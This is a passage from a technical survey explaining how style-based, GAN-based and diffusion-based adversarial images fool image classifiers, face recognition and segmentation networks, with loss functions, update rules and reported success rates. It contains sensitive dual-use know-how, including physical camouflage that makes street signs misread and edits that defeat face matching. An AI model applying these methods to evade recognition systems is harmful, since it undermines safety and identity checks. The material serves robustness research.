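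Changing these statistics can change the predicted label because classifiers use them too. Many classifiers average each channel over the picture just before the last layer, then compute each class's score as a weighted sum of the averages. Suppose the score for "dog" minus the score for "truck" is $0.5a - 0.4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the averages of two channels. If both averages are 4, the difference is 0.4 and the label is "dog". Dividing $a$ by 1.2 and multiplying $b$ by 1.2 makes the difference about −0.25, and the label becomes "truck". A real network has hundreds of channels, so smaller changes to each can together change the label.

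### Training the decoder

An attacker can submit only pictures to a classifier, not altered features, so the feature space attack of Xu and colleagues needs a decoder to turn altered features back into a picture. The encoder that extracts the features is the first part of VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs. It stays fixed throughout and need not be part of the classifier under attack.

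Huang and Belongie had trained a similar decoder with photographs as content and paintings as style, so its outputs looked like paintings. To keep adversarial images inconspicuous, Xu and colleagues instead trained their decoder on pairs of photographs of the same class from the target classifier's training data, so that it would learn how style varies among ordinary photographs.

For a content photograph $x_p$ and a style photograph $x_q$, AdaIN combines their features into $B^o$, with the pattern of the first and the statistics of the second. The decoder turns $B^o$ into a picture $x_r$. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

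$$L_{\text{content}} = \|f(x_r) - B^o\|_2$$

$$L_{\text{style}} = \sum_{i\in L} \|\mu(\phi_i(x_q)) - \mu(\phi_i(x_r))\|_2 + \sum_{i\in L}\|\sigma(\phi_i(x_q)) - \sigma(\phi_i(x_r))\|_2$$

The content loss measures how far the new picture's features, extracted with the encoder $f$, are from the intended ones. The style loss compares the new picture's statistics with those of the style photograph at several layers $\phi_i$ of the encoder. Xu and colleagues used four layers for ImageNet and two for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

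Neither loss compares pixels, so the decoder doesn't reproduce a photograph exactly even when its style is unchanged. On CIFAR-10, with a PGD-trained network, encoding and decoding alone produced an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.19, compared with 0.27 for the full attack and 0.03 for PGD. On ImageNet, the distance was nearly 0.9 with or without a change of style. The large pixel distances that Xu and colleagues report for their attack are therefore partly reconstruction error. But the decoder doesn't cause the misclassifications, since the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 77.8% accurate on the original photographs and 77.4% accurate on decoded ones.

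### Feature augmentation

Once the decoder is trained, the attacker needs only the picture to be altered. In the variant called feature augmentation, the attack scales the mean and deviation of each channel separately:

$$a(B)_{h,w,c} = e^{\tau^\sigma_c}\,(B_{h,w,c} - \mu_c) + e^{\tau^\mu_c}\,\mu_c, \qquad |\tau^\sigma_c| \le \varepsilon,\; |\tau^\mu_c| \le \varepsilon$$

$B_{h,w,c}$ is the value at row $h$ and column $w$ of channel $c$. The attacker chooses $\tau^\sigma_c$ and $\tau^\mu_c$, which scale the deviation by $e^{\tau^\sigma_c}$ and the mean by $e^{\tau^\mu_c}$.

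Take the channel with values 1, 2, 3 and 6 again. The differences from the mean are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Scaling the deviation by 1.5 turns them into −3, −1.5, 0 and 4.5. Scaling the mean by 1.2 moves it from 3 to 3.6, so the new values are 0.6, 2.1, 3.6 and 8.1.

Xu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to ln 1.5 for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do, and to ln 2 for targeted attacks. The factors can therefore range from about 0.67 to 1.5 in untargeted attacks and from 0.5 to 2 in targeted ones. A logarithmic bound counts doubling and halving as changes of equal size, whereas letting the factor vary by ±1 would permit both doubling a channel and reducing it to zero. Because the factors multiply the existing statistics, a channel that is zero everywhere stays zero, so augmentation cannot directly introduce a feature that the encoder did not detect in the picture.

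Small factors are enough to fool an undefended network. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, reports that a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from about 78% with no change of style to 23% when the largest factor allowed was 1.2, and to 5% when it was 1.5. People found the results fairly realistic, choosing the altered picture over the original in 41.9% of comparisons. Pixel-based adversarial training gave classifiers little protection.

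The search for the factors repeats four steps:

1. Scale the features with the current factors.
2. Decode the scaled features into a picture.
3. Run the classifier on the picture to get the adversarial loss, and run the encoder on it to get the content loss.
4. Send the gradient of both losses back through the decoder and update the factors.

The content loss has the same form as in training, and measures how closely the decoded picture's features match those the attacker asked for. The attack needs it because many combinations of factors produce features that no real picture has. On ImageNet, for instance, the encoder's last layer never returns a negative number, but scaling the deviation in the example by 1.5 and the mean by 0.8 would make the first value −0.6. The decoder then returns a picture that has different features from those requested and may not look natural.

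Even with this loss, the attack changes the pattern within each channel, which is supposed to hold the content. Xu and colleagues measured feature distances after normalising every channel to the same mean and standard deviation. This removes any pure change of statistics, so the remaining distance comes from changes in the pattern. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the $L_2$ distance was 25.1 for the decoder alone, 43.4 for the full attack and 41.7 for PGD. They present the similarity between the full attack and PGD as a sign that the attack makes only modest changes in feature space. It also means that the attack disturbs the supposed content about as much as PGD noise does, at least when measured with VGG-19.

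### Feature interpolation

The other variant, feature interpolation, takes its styles from real pictures. The attacker supplies $k$ images as style prototypes, and the attack replaces the picture's statistics with a weighted mixture of theirs:

$$a(B)_{h,w,c} = \sigma_{i,c}\,\frac{B_{h,w,c} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \mu_{i,c}$$

This is AdaIN with a mixed style, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are weighted averages of the prototypes' means and deviations. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Suppose one prototype has a mean of 2 and a deviation of 1 in our channel, and another has a mean of 6 and a deviation of 3. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a mean of 3 and a deviation of 1.5, so the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 become roughly 1.4, 2.2, 3.0 and 5.4. After each update, the attack sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest.

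Interpolation applies the same weights to every channel, so the attacker can't raise one channel and lower its neighbour at will, and the statistics always lie between those of real pictures. But no bound keeps the new style close to the original. Unless the picture's own statistics are a mixture of the prototypes', the attack must change its style even when no change is needed to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues found that interpolation and augmentation performed similarly, and used augmentation by default.

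### Clipped gradients and Adam

PGD's sign step was an obvious candidate for the search, but it tended to produce a large content loss. Keeping the factors within their bounds with a tanh function, as some pixel attacks do, caused numerical instability. Xu and colleagues instead limited every entry of the gradient to

$$\|\nabla L\|_\infty \le \frac{10}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of variables. They passed the clipped gradient to Adam, an optimiser that sets each variable's step from running averages of its past gradients and their squares.

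They do not explain why sign steps fail, but a likely reason is that the sign discards the size of the gradient. This does little harm in pixel space, because changing an unimportant pixel by two brightness levels is barely visible. In feature space, a full step in an unimportant channel alters a feature across the whole picture and may produce features that the decoder cannot render. Clipping removes only the extreme gradients. Adam, however, also evens out step sizes, and its first step is close to a sign step. Its advantage must therefore come later in the search, when gradients that keep changing direction cancel in the running average.

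### Do two images of one class differ only in style?

Xu and colleagues treat two photographs of the same class as having the same content and differing only in style. This is clearly false as a description of photographs, since two pictures of dogs can differ in breed, pose, background and the number of dogs.

An object's size in the picture affects the feature statistics. Suppose a channel responds to fur with a value of 8 and to everything else with 0. If a dog fills a quarter of the picture, the channel's mean is 2. If the photographer steps closer and the dog fills three quarters, the mean is 6. The standard deviation is about 3.5 in both cases. AdaIN would treat the tripled mean as a change of style, although only the dog's size in the picture has changed.

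The false assumption is less harmful than it may seem, because the decoder's target is the first photograph's pattern with the second one's statistics, not the second photograph itself. This target exists whether or not the two photographs share their content. The assumption mainly affects which changes the decoder is trained to produce. Some come from lighting and colour, and others from the size of the dog or the kind of background. The decoder learns to produce both kinds, and nothing in its training distinguishes them.

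The attack's results also show that the statistics describe more than style. Xu and colleagues changed only the means in some pictures and only the deviations in others. The means mostly affected the background and overall colour tone, while the deviations affected relative colour and the shape of the object. With encoders that used more layers of VGG-19, the attack altered outlines and textures as well as colours. A deeper layer responds to a larger part of the picture, so its channels are more likely to detect whole parts of objects. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a method for judging whether a classifier's predictions are correct. The method avoids some of this problem by taking style statistics from the first layer only, on the grounds that shallow layers capture much of the style.

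Another weakness is that each factor applies to the whole picture, so a texture that would look ordinary on a wall can also appear on an animal. *D-square-B* (2020), which introduces a newer attack by three of the same researchers, shows a photograph of a cat that the feature space attack covered in a checkerboard-like pattern. One picture is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the flaw is to be expected when the statistics are global.

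More recent work has made the changes local. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) trains a model that outlines objects, and computes a separate, bounded change of mean and deviation for each object. It prefers these changes to PGD noise because they resemble real differences in lighting, colour and material, whereas models can learn to filter out fine noise. (Training methods can also apply such changes without any decoder. Adversarial Batch Normalization, for example, perturbs the statistics inside the classifier itself.)

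The statistics can also change when the visible style does not. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 images before and after PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Both attacks shifted the channel means and standard deviations and made them more similar across images, which gives the classifier less information to distinguish the images. Ordinary adversarial pixel noise therefore changes the same statistics as a style attack. *StyleGuard* (2025) uses this to protect artists from imitation. It perturbs their pictures so that the statistics move towards those of a different art movement, which makes the artist's real style harder to learn for an image generator trained on the pictures.

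The mean and standard deviation describe style only loosely, and neither bounding them nor using same-class pairs guarantees that the object stays recognizable.

### Making the attack transfer

The original attack needs gradients from the target classifier, and its images rarely fool a classifier that the attacker hasn't seen. In *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) ran it against an ensemble of three ImageNet networks, with factors of up to 3 and 500 steps. It fooled the ensemble on 54.2% of the images, but a separate test network on only 12.4%.

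Their own version keeps the scaling formula and the decoder but returns to sign steps:

$$m_{t+1} = \gamma\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_\tau L}{\|\nabla_\tau L\|_1}, \qquad \tau_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\tau_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $m$ is a momentum term that accumulates past gradients, $\gamma$ sets how slowly they fade, and $\Pi$ brings the factors back within the budget. The update has a minus sign because the attacker minimises a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to an error. Momentum keeps the search from depending too much on the current gradient. With a probability of 0.7, the attack also randomly resizes and pads the decoded picture before the classifier processes it. This makes the search less likely to favour changes that work only at one exact size, which are likely to depend on details of one network.

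The budget varies by picture because some pictures are closer than others to the boundary between two classes. Liu and colleagues set aside a second group of networks for validation. The attack starts with a small budget and raises it in up to five stages, each starting from the result of the last. It stops when the validation networks give the true class a probability below a threshold. Since the attack never uses gradients from these networks, fooling them is some evidence that the picture will fool other networks.

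The full method fooled the ensemble on 95.5% of the images and the test network on 58.3%. Most of the improvement in transfer came from the new search. The transfer rate was already 48.3% with random resizing and sign steps but without momentum or the validation networks. Momentum raised it to 51.3%, and the adaptive budget added the remaining seven points while allowing slightly larger changes on average.

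These results weaken the case against sign steps, because Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded far more often than the original, even on the networks that supplied the gradients. However, they do not report the content loss, so the original objection that sign steps make the pictures harder to decode may still hold. The 58.3% figure is also somewhat optimistic for a black-box attack, because they chose the stopping threshold that worked best on the test network.

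Liu and colleagues won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet with the same adaptive budget, but their entry used pixel noise instead of style. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such attacks with human viewers, could not establish that the style version's pictures are indistinguishable from real ones.

### Adversarial Camouflage

The feature space attack uses whatever change of style fools the classifier, whereas AdvCam, from *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020), lets the attacker choose the style. AdvCam is mainly for attacks on real objects. A camera would not pick up faint noise on them, so the change has to be large and should look like something that belongs there, such as rust or snow on a traffic sign.

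The attacker marks a region of the picture and supplies an image of the desired style. AdvCam has no decoder. It adjusts the pixels in the region directly to minimise

$$L = L_s + L_c + L_m + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

and restores the pixels outside the region after every step. $L_s$ measures the distance from the chosen style and $L_c$ the change in the deeper features of the original picture. $L_m$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the surface smooth. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. The content loss is optional, since a small patch of bare wall has little content to protect.

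The attack has no perturbation budget. The weight $\lambda$ balances fooling the classifier against keeping the chosen look, and Duan and colleagues raised it from 1,000 to 10,000 in steps of 1,000 until the attack succeeded. In tests on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, a higher weight increased the success rate by up to 20%, and a larger region increased it by up to 40%.

AdvCam measures style with Gram matrices instead of means and deviations, which capture overlapping but different information. A channel's entry with itself in the Gram matrix is the sum of its squared values. For a channel with the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, that sum is 50. A channel with the value 3.54 at all four positions also gives about 50, even though its values don't vary at all. *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), a review, describes this ambiguity as the main reason why Gram-based style transfer can be unstable. However, the Gram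 matrix also records which features occur together, such as brown patches with rough edges, and separate means and deviations do not.

To attack real objects, AdvCam places the altered picture on random backgrounds during the search, and rotates, resizes and recolours it to imitate changes of viewpoint and light. Duan and colleagues printed the results, put them on or in place of the objects, and took 20 photographs from different distances and angles. The classifier labelled a street sign with natural-looking stains as a "barbershop", and a wood-textured patch on a tree as a "street sign". PGD needed a budget of 128/255 to succeed in the tree test, which made its pattern easy to see. The attacker computed the changes on one VGG-19 network and tested them on another trained separately, so the attacker knew the target's design but did not need its exact parameters.

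AdvCam can also change the style of something other than the object being classified. In one example, a pattern hidden in a price tag made the classifier label a revolver "toilet tissue". In another, altered posters on a wall made it label the minivan parked in front of them "traffic light". Such pictures can look natural because a person has chosen a plausible style and place for the change. Having to make both choices by hand for every picture is AdvCam's main practical limitation.

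## How do StyleGAN and diffusion models produce natural-looking adversarial images?

The feature space attack has to guard against features that no real picture has. An attacker can avoid much of this problem by searching the inputs of an image generator instead. The generator turns a latent code, a vector of numbers, into a picture. After training, most ordinary codes give a fairly realistic picture, so the attacker can look for a code whose picture the classifier gets wrong.

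### Searching a generator's latent space

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, searched the latent codes of an AC-GAN. This is a GAN whose generator takes a class label as well as a code, and which includes an auxiliary classifier that learns to recognise the class of each picture. Suppose the attacker wants a handwritten 3 that the target classifier reads as an 8. The attacker sets the generator's label to 3, draws a random code $z^0$, and adjusts it to minimise

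$$L = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})) + \lambda_1 L_1(z, z^0) - \lambda_2 \log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $f$ the classifier under attack and $c$ the auxiliary classifier. The first term falls as $f$ becomes more confident that the picture is an 8. $L_1$ penalises the code for moving more than a small margin away from $z^0$, because otherwise the search might reach the same picture from every starting point. The last term keeps $c$ confident that the picture is a 3, so $c$ takes the place of a human judge. This works only if the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed.

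They tested the search on two MNIST networks with certified defences, which come with a proof that small pixel changes cannot fool the network on most images. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1, no attack could succeed on more than 35.0% of images for one network or 5.8% for the other. The latent search succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. The proofs still hold because the new digits were not within 0.1 of any particular original.

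All the generated digits in this test fooled the network. The success rate is the share of images that people labelled as the intended digit, so the failures came from the generator. For images meant to show a 1, the success rate was only 48.3% for one network and 57.3% for the other.

A second version of the attack adds a learned noise pattern to the generated picture and uses a tanh function to keep the noise small, as the additive generators do. In both versions, the attacker has little control over what changes. Poursaeed and colleagues point out that the entries of an AC-GAN's code have no known meaning, so the attacker can't, for example, change the colours without changing the shape.

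### From latent code to image in StyleGAN

StyleGAN gives the attacker more control because it splits the code's influence between many layers. It makes a picture in four steps:

1. A mapping network with eight layers turns the latent code $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$.
2. For each layer of a second network, the synthesis network, a learned linear transformation turns $w$ into style variables $y$. These are a scale and a shift for every channel.
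3. Each layer of the synthesis network also receives its noise input, a one-channel image that varies the fine detail. The network scales it for each channel and adds the result, $\eta$, to its activations.
4. Adaptive instance normalization then gives each channel the scale and shift from step 2, where style transfer would use the statistics of a style picture.

The synthesis network starts with a very coarse grid and ends at full resolution, so the first layers affect large structures and the last layers affect details. Poursaeed and colleagues divided its 18 layers into three groups of six. In the bedroom generator, the coarse layers control the camera position, the middle layers the furniture, and the fine layers the colours and materials.

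### The two update rules

The attack of Poursaeed and colleagues leaves $z$ and $w$ alone and changes the style variables and the noise directly. It starts from the values that produced an ordinary picture $x$ and repeats

$$y^{(t+1)} = y^{(t)} - \alpha_y\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{y} J(F(g(y^{(t)}, \eta^{(t)})),\, ll_x)\big)$$

$$\eta^{(t+1)} = \eta^{(t)} - \alpha_\eta\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\eta} J(F(g(y^{(t)}, \eta^{(t)})),\, ll_x)\big)$$

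$F$ is the classifier, $J$ is its loss, and $ll_x$ is the class to which $F$ assigns the lowest probability for the original picture. Because of the minus sign, each step lowers the loss on this class. The attacker could also raise the loss on the true class, as PGD does, but Poursaeed and colleagues found this less effective. For a targeted attack, the chosen class replaces $ll_x$.

For untargeted attacks on LSUN, the step sizes were $\alpha_y$ = 0.004 for style variables and $\alpha_\eta$ = 0.2 for noise variables. Ten steps can move a style variable by at most 0.04 and a noise variable by at most 2. The style step has to be smaller because one style variable affects a channel across the whole picture, while one noise variable affects a single position and its surroundings.

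There is no projection step and no limit on how much the pixels change. The attack stops when the classifier makes an error, so the number of steps is the only limit on the distance from the original. Poursaeed and colleagues counted the steps for 1,000 random images and found these averages:

| Attack | Noise | Style |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, untargeted | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| LSUN, targeted | 4.5 | 9.1 |
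| CelebA-HQ faces | 6.2 | 7.3 |

Noise needed fewer steps in all three cases, but this depends partly on the step sizes. On CelebA-HQ, where the task was to classify faces as male or female, the noise step was 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the gap was much smaller. The step counts also varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 4.2 for targeted style attacks.

Style attacks were more effective than noise attacks against a classifier with randomised smoothing, a certified defence that classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. The classifier's accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on images with altered noise inputs and 21.7% on images with altered style variables. Averaging over random noise probably removes some of the fine detail the noise attack depends on, but it does little against changes in colour or layout.

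The noise attack makes barely visible changes, while the style attack can change colours and poses and even add or remove objects. Poursaeed and colleagues say that coarse style changes do not alter the label, and they criticise an earlier StyleGAN method that changed only the fine layers as a precaution. They are probably right for many pictures, since a bedroom seen from another angle is still a bedroom. But removing the bed may change the label, and the update rules do not distinguish the bed from a lamp. Using a small number of steps makes such changes less likely but does not rule them out.

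### Attacking segmentation networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road or sky. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked one using SPADE, a generator that turns a map of labels into a matching photograph. StyleGAN applies one scale and one shift to a whole channel, but SPADE uses the label map to compute a separate scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ for each position. This lets the attack change the sky without altering the road.

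The attack starts from SPADE's values for $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and changes them at every layer, in steps of 0.001, to raise the segmentation network's loss. Ten steps of the attack reduced the share of pixels the network labelled correctly from 67.9% on clean test images to 2.7%. A similar attack on an object detector reduced its average precision, a measure of how well it finds and names objects, from 39.0% to 2.0%.

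The label map gives the correct label for every pixel, so nobody has to annotate the new image. But changing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ near the edge of an object could move the edge, making the map slightly wrong. The human evaluation covered only the StyleGAN images, so it isn't known how often this happens.

### Starting from a real photograph

The attacks described so far start from a picture that the generator made. To alter a real photograph, the attacker first needs to find inputs that make the generator reproduce it, which is called inversion. Poursaeed and colleagues adjust $y$ and $\eta$ until the generated picture is close to the photograph, measuring distance in a network's features instead of in pixels. They then apply the same update rules as before. Because this edits the reconstruction, the final picture lacks any detail lost in the inversion. The reconstructions were best for faces.

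The most developed attack of this kind is also for faces. BoundStyle, from Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, attacks face recognition systems with StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator. These systems turn each face into a feature vector and accept two photographs as the same person if their vectors are similar enough. BoundStyle edits one photograph so that it no longer matches another photograph of the same person, by minimising

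$$L_{\text{atk}} = \text{sim}\big(F(C(G(l+\delta))),\, F(C(x_e))\big)$$

Here $l$ is the inverted latent code and $\delta$ is the change to it. $G$ is the generator, $C$ crops and aligns the face, $F$ extracts the feature vector, and $x_e$ is the photograph on file. The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors.

BoundStyle explicitly limits the edit by keeping the $L_2$ length of $\delta$ within a budget $\beta$ (unrelated to SPADE's shift $\beta$). The search starts at a random point within the budget. At each step, it divides the gradient by its largest entry, multiplies it by the step size and subtracts the result from $\delta$. If $\delta$ then exceeds the budget, the search shrinks it back to length $\beta$.

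For example, suppose $\delta$ has only two entries, both zero, and the budget and step size are both 3. If the gradient is (0.02, −0.01), the step gives (−3, 1.5). Its length is about 3.35, so the projection shrinks it to (−2.68, 1.34). This keeps the proportions of the gradient's entries, whereas a sign step would have moved both entries by the same amount. Shapira and colleagues also set the step size equal to the budget, so the search takes large steps and often ends at the edge of the permitted region.

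Three measures keep the face realistic and recognisable. The budget limits the size of the edit. The inversion starts with an encoder's estimate of the latent code and refines it by gradient descent. Pivotal tuning then adjusts the generator's weights so that it reproduces the face more exactly and still allows edits around it. The directions that the attack uses most change attributes such as age, pose and lighting.

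A budget of 3 reduced the average accuracy of seven undefended systems on LFW, one set of face pairs, from above 99% to about 46%. Accuracy here is the share of same-person pairs that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept about 1% of different-person pairs. But people also found the faces much harder to match at this budget. At a budget of 2, the systems still accepted between 69% and 79% of same-person pairs.

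### How much faster is BoundStyle than DiffPrivate?

Shapira and colleagues compared BoundStyle with DiffPrivate, which they describe as the most recent and strongest attack of this type on face recognition. DiffPrivate changes a latent code of a diffusion model instead of StyleGAN's. BoundStyle was roughly 9.5 times faster on the same GPU, taking about 8.3 seconds per image compared with about 79.1 for DiffPrivate.

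Part of this difference comes from the number of iterations, which was 30 for BoundStyle and up to 70 for DiffPrivate. If both used all of their iterations, each iteration took about 0.28 seconds for BoundStyle and 1.13 seconds for DiffPrivate, so BoundStyle was also about four times as fast per iteration.

The 8.3 seconds probably do not include inversion, since thirty iterations of the attack alone take about six seconds and inverting an image takes another 150 optimisation steps. For the training set of 52,269 pairs, Shapira and colleagues report about nine days of computation on one processor for inversion and tuning, or around 15 seconds a pair. An attacker would have to spend roughly this long once on each new photograph. Adversarial training can reuse the same latent codes in every run, which makes the computation easier to justify.

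DiffPrivate was stronger when it had enough time. At the largest budgets, it reduced average accuracy on LFW to about 35.5%, ten points lower than BoundStyle. But with a limit of six seconds, it left one system 98.6% accurate, while BoundStyle reduced the same system's accuracy to 50.9%. BoundStyle's edits also transferred better to systems other than the one that supplied the gradient. DiffPrivate seems to hide some pixel noise in its pictures, which may partly explain the difference.

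### Diffusion models and Diff-PGD

A diffusion model generates a picture gradually, by removing noise. Its training data are pictures with different amounts of noise mixed in:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases, so the last $x_t$ is almost pure noise. The network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step.

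The same process can clean up an existing picture. We add a moderate amount of noise, and the model removes it, keeping the main content but redrawing the details to look like those of real photographs. This also removes much of an ordinary adversarial perturbation, because real photographs don't contain PGD's noise patterns.

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, turned this defence into an attack called Diff-PGD. It is PGD with the cleaning process placed in front of the classifier:

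$$x_0^t = \text{SDEdit}(x^t, K), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x_0^t, y))\big)$$

Here $t$ is the attack step. SDEdit cleans the picture by adding noise for $K$ steps and then removing it for $K$ steps. The classifier processes the cleaned picture $x_0^t$, and the gradient passes back through the denoising steps to the picture $x^t$. Changes that the denoiser would erase have little effect on the loss, so the attack tends to find changes that survive denoising. The projection is the usual pixel projection.

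Diff-PGD returns both $x^t$ after the last step, which stays within the pixel budget, and a denoised version of it, which looks more realistic but has no strict pixel limit. The realism therefore comes from the denoiser, while the pixel budget and a small $K$ keep the image close to the original photograph. Xue and colleagues found that $K$ worked well at 10% to 30% of the model's total steps.

This arrangement also simplifies attacks with a chosen style. Xue and colleagues first apply the style without using the classifier, then run Diff-PGD inside the chosen region, so they don't have to balance a style loss against an adversarial loss as AdvCam does.

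### Guiding the sampling

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, work inside the generation process instead. ScoreAdv starts with pure noise and generates a picture of the true class $y$, but after each denoising step it pushes the unfinished picture slightly towards the wrong class:

$$v = u + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_u \log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid u)$$

Here $u$ is the unfinished picture after ordinary denoising, $v$ is the same picture after the push, and $f(y_{\text{target}} \mid u)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. The strength of the push depends on a constant $s$ and on $\sigma_t$, the amount of random noise at that step. The next denoising step may then repair anything unrealistic that the push introduced. The method doesn't limit changes to the pixels or the latent code, so it relies on alternating between denoising and pushing to keep the picture realistic.

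The attacker can also supply a reference photograph. ScoreAdv computes a saliency map, which marks the parts of the photograph that matter most for its true class, and blends those parts into the unfinished picture. Where the map is 0.8, the blend takes 80% from the photograph (with the right amount of noise added) and 20% from the unfinished picture. After each complete run, ScoreAdv adjusts the starting noise to make the target class more likely and generates again.

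When ScoreAdv used gradients from a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, it fooled that classifier 97.6% of the time and nine others 51.2% of the time on average. The corresponding rates for PGD were 94.4% and 23.8%. On the other classifiers, ScoreAdv beat AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion attack, by only 1.5 percentage points, but by 7.2 points when the gradients came from VGG-19.

These rates are hard to compare with those of an attack that alters photographs, because ScoreAdv makes new pictures. A classifier may mislabel some of them even without an attack, and a few may also fail to show the intended class, as many of Song and colleagues' 1s did.

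### Preference alignment

To alter a given photograph with a diffusion model, the attacker can invert it to a noisy latent $z_T$ that the model turns back into almost the same picture, and then change $z_T$. This is difficult because a small change to $z_T$ can produce a very different picture. The attacker can add a penalty for departing from the original, but this conflicts with the goal of fooling the classifier, because the easiest way to fool a classifier is to damage the picture.

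Preference alignment usually means adjusting a model so that people like its pictures better. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the preferences of an attacker, who wants a picture that looks like the original and fools classifiers. They deal with these two aims one after the other. (They are a different team from the Jiang and colleagues who trained additive generators.)

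The first stage fits the model to one photograph. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of additional weights $\Delta\theta$, a technique called LoRA. These weights maximise

$$R_s(\Delta\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}$ is the model's prediction of the noise, $z_t$ is the photograph's latent with noise added, and $c$ is a text description. This is the ordinary training objective of a diffusion model, applied to a single picture. Afterwards, the model tends to return to that picture even when its latent changes a little.

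The second stage changes $z_T$ to raise the loss of a substitute classifier, using ten sign steps of 0.04 with momentum. Each entry of $z_T$ can change by at most 0.4, the most that ten steps allow. During the last ten denoising steps, the attack also pushes the partly denoised image towards misclassification, much as ScoreAdv does.

The first stage alone adds few errors. Ten classifiers mislabelled an average of 7.6% of the reconstructions, compared with 6.8% of the original photographs. With both stages, and ResNet-50 as the substitute, the attack fooled the nine other classifiers 88.0% of the time. ACA, an earlier attack on diffusion latents, reached 59.5%, and a version of Diff-PGD with momentum reached 57.5%.

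The pictures were also closer to the originals on LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's features, at 0.23 compared with 0.37 for ACA and 0.29 for Diff-PGD. When Jiang and colleagues changed the numerical form of the text description instead of the latent, the distance fell to 0.09, but the success rate also fell, to 62.1%.

### Memory, inversion error and IDATA

These attacks all need gradients, and computing a gradient through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store the intermediate results of every step. Diff-PGD saves memory by taking larger steps, in one setting replacing 100 denoising steps with four. Jiang and colleagues store only some of the results and recompute the rest when needed. This takes longer, but it gave much better results than approximating the gradient by skipping over the denoising steps (88.0% versus 75.3%).

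Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, avoid storing the results at all by making each step exactly reversible. Ordinary denoising is not. One deterministic step has the form

$$z_{t-1} = a\,z_t + b\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Going backwards from $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$ requires the predicted noise at $z_t$, but $z_t$ is what we are trying to find. The usual inversion uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead, which introduces a small error. For example, if $a$ = 1, $b$ = 0.1, and the network's prediction is the square of its input, a latent of 2 becomes 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4. Going back from 2.4 gives 2.4 − 0.1 × 5.76 = 1.824, not 2.

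IDATA, which borrows this idea from an earlier inversion method, keeps two copies of the latent and updates each one using the other. If both start at 2, the first becomes 2.4 as before. The second uses the prediction at the first copy's new value, so it becomes 2 + 0.1 × 5.76 = 2.576. We can undo these steps in reverse order. Since we know 2.4, we can recompute the 0.576 and recover the second copy's old value, 2.576 − 0.576 = 2. From that 2 we can recompute the 0.4 and recover the first copy's, 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. The actual method also mixes the two copies after each step, which is reversible too.

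The computer can therefore reconstruct each intermediate result when the gradient calculation needs it. For an attack through 20 denoising steps, this reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes without making the attack less successful. Adding more steps barely increases peak memory.

To keep the pictures natural, IDATA changes only the low-frequency part of the latent, which holds the broad shapes, and adds LPIPS to the loss. Pan and colleagues say that the low-frequency restriction makes the attack transfer better between networks. Their comparison doesn't directly support this, because adding the restriction lowered the average success rate from 67.1% to 64.4%. But it also made the pictures more similar to the originals, reducing LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.143, so the restriction may still improve transfer between attacks compared at the same visual distance.

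IDATA had the highest average success rate with each of four substitute networks, but it beat the next best attack by only 0.8 to 1.8 points, so its memory saving is a clearer advance than its gain in success. The comparison doesn't include the preference-alignment attack, but both studies tested ACA with ResNet-50 as the substitute, which allows a rough comparison. Preference alignment beat ACA by about 28 points and IDATA beat ACA by about two, though the target networks and settings differed. IDATA's LPIPS distance was much smaller, at 0.133 compared with 0.23.

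### Where each kind of model falls short

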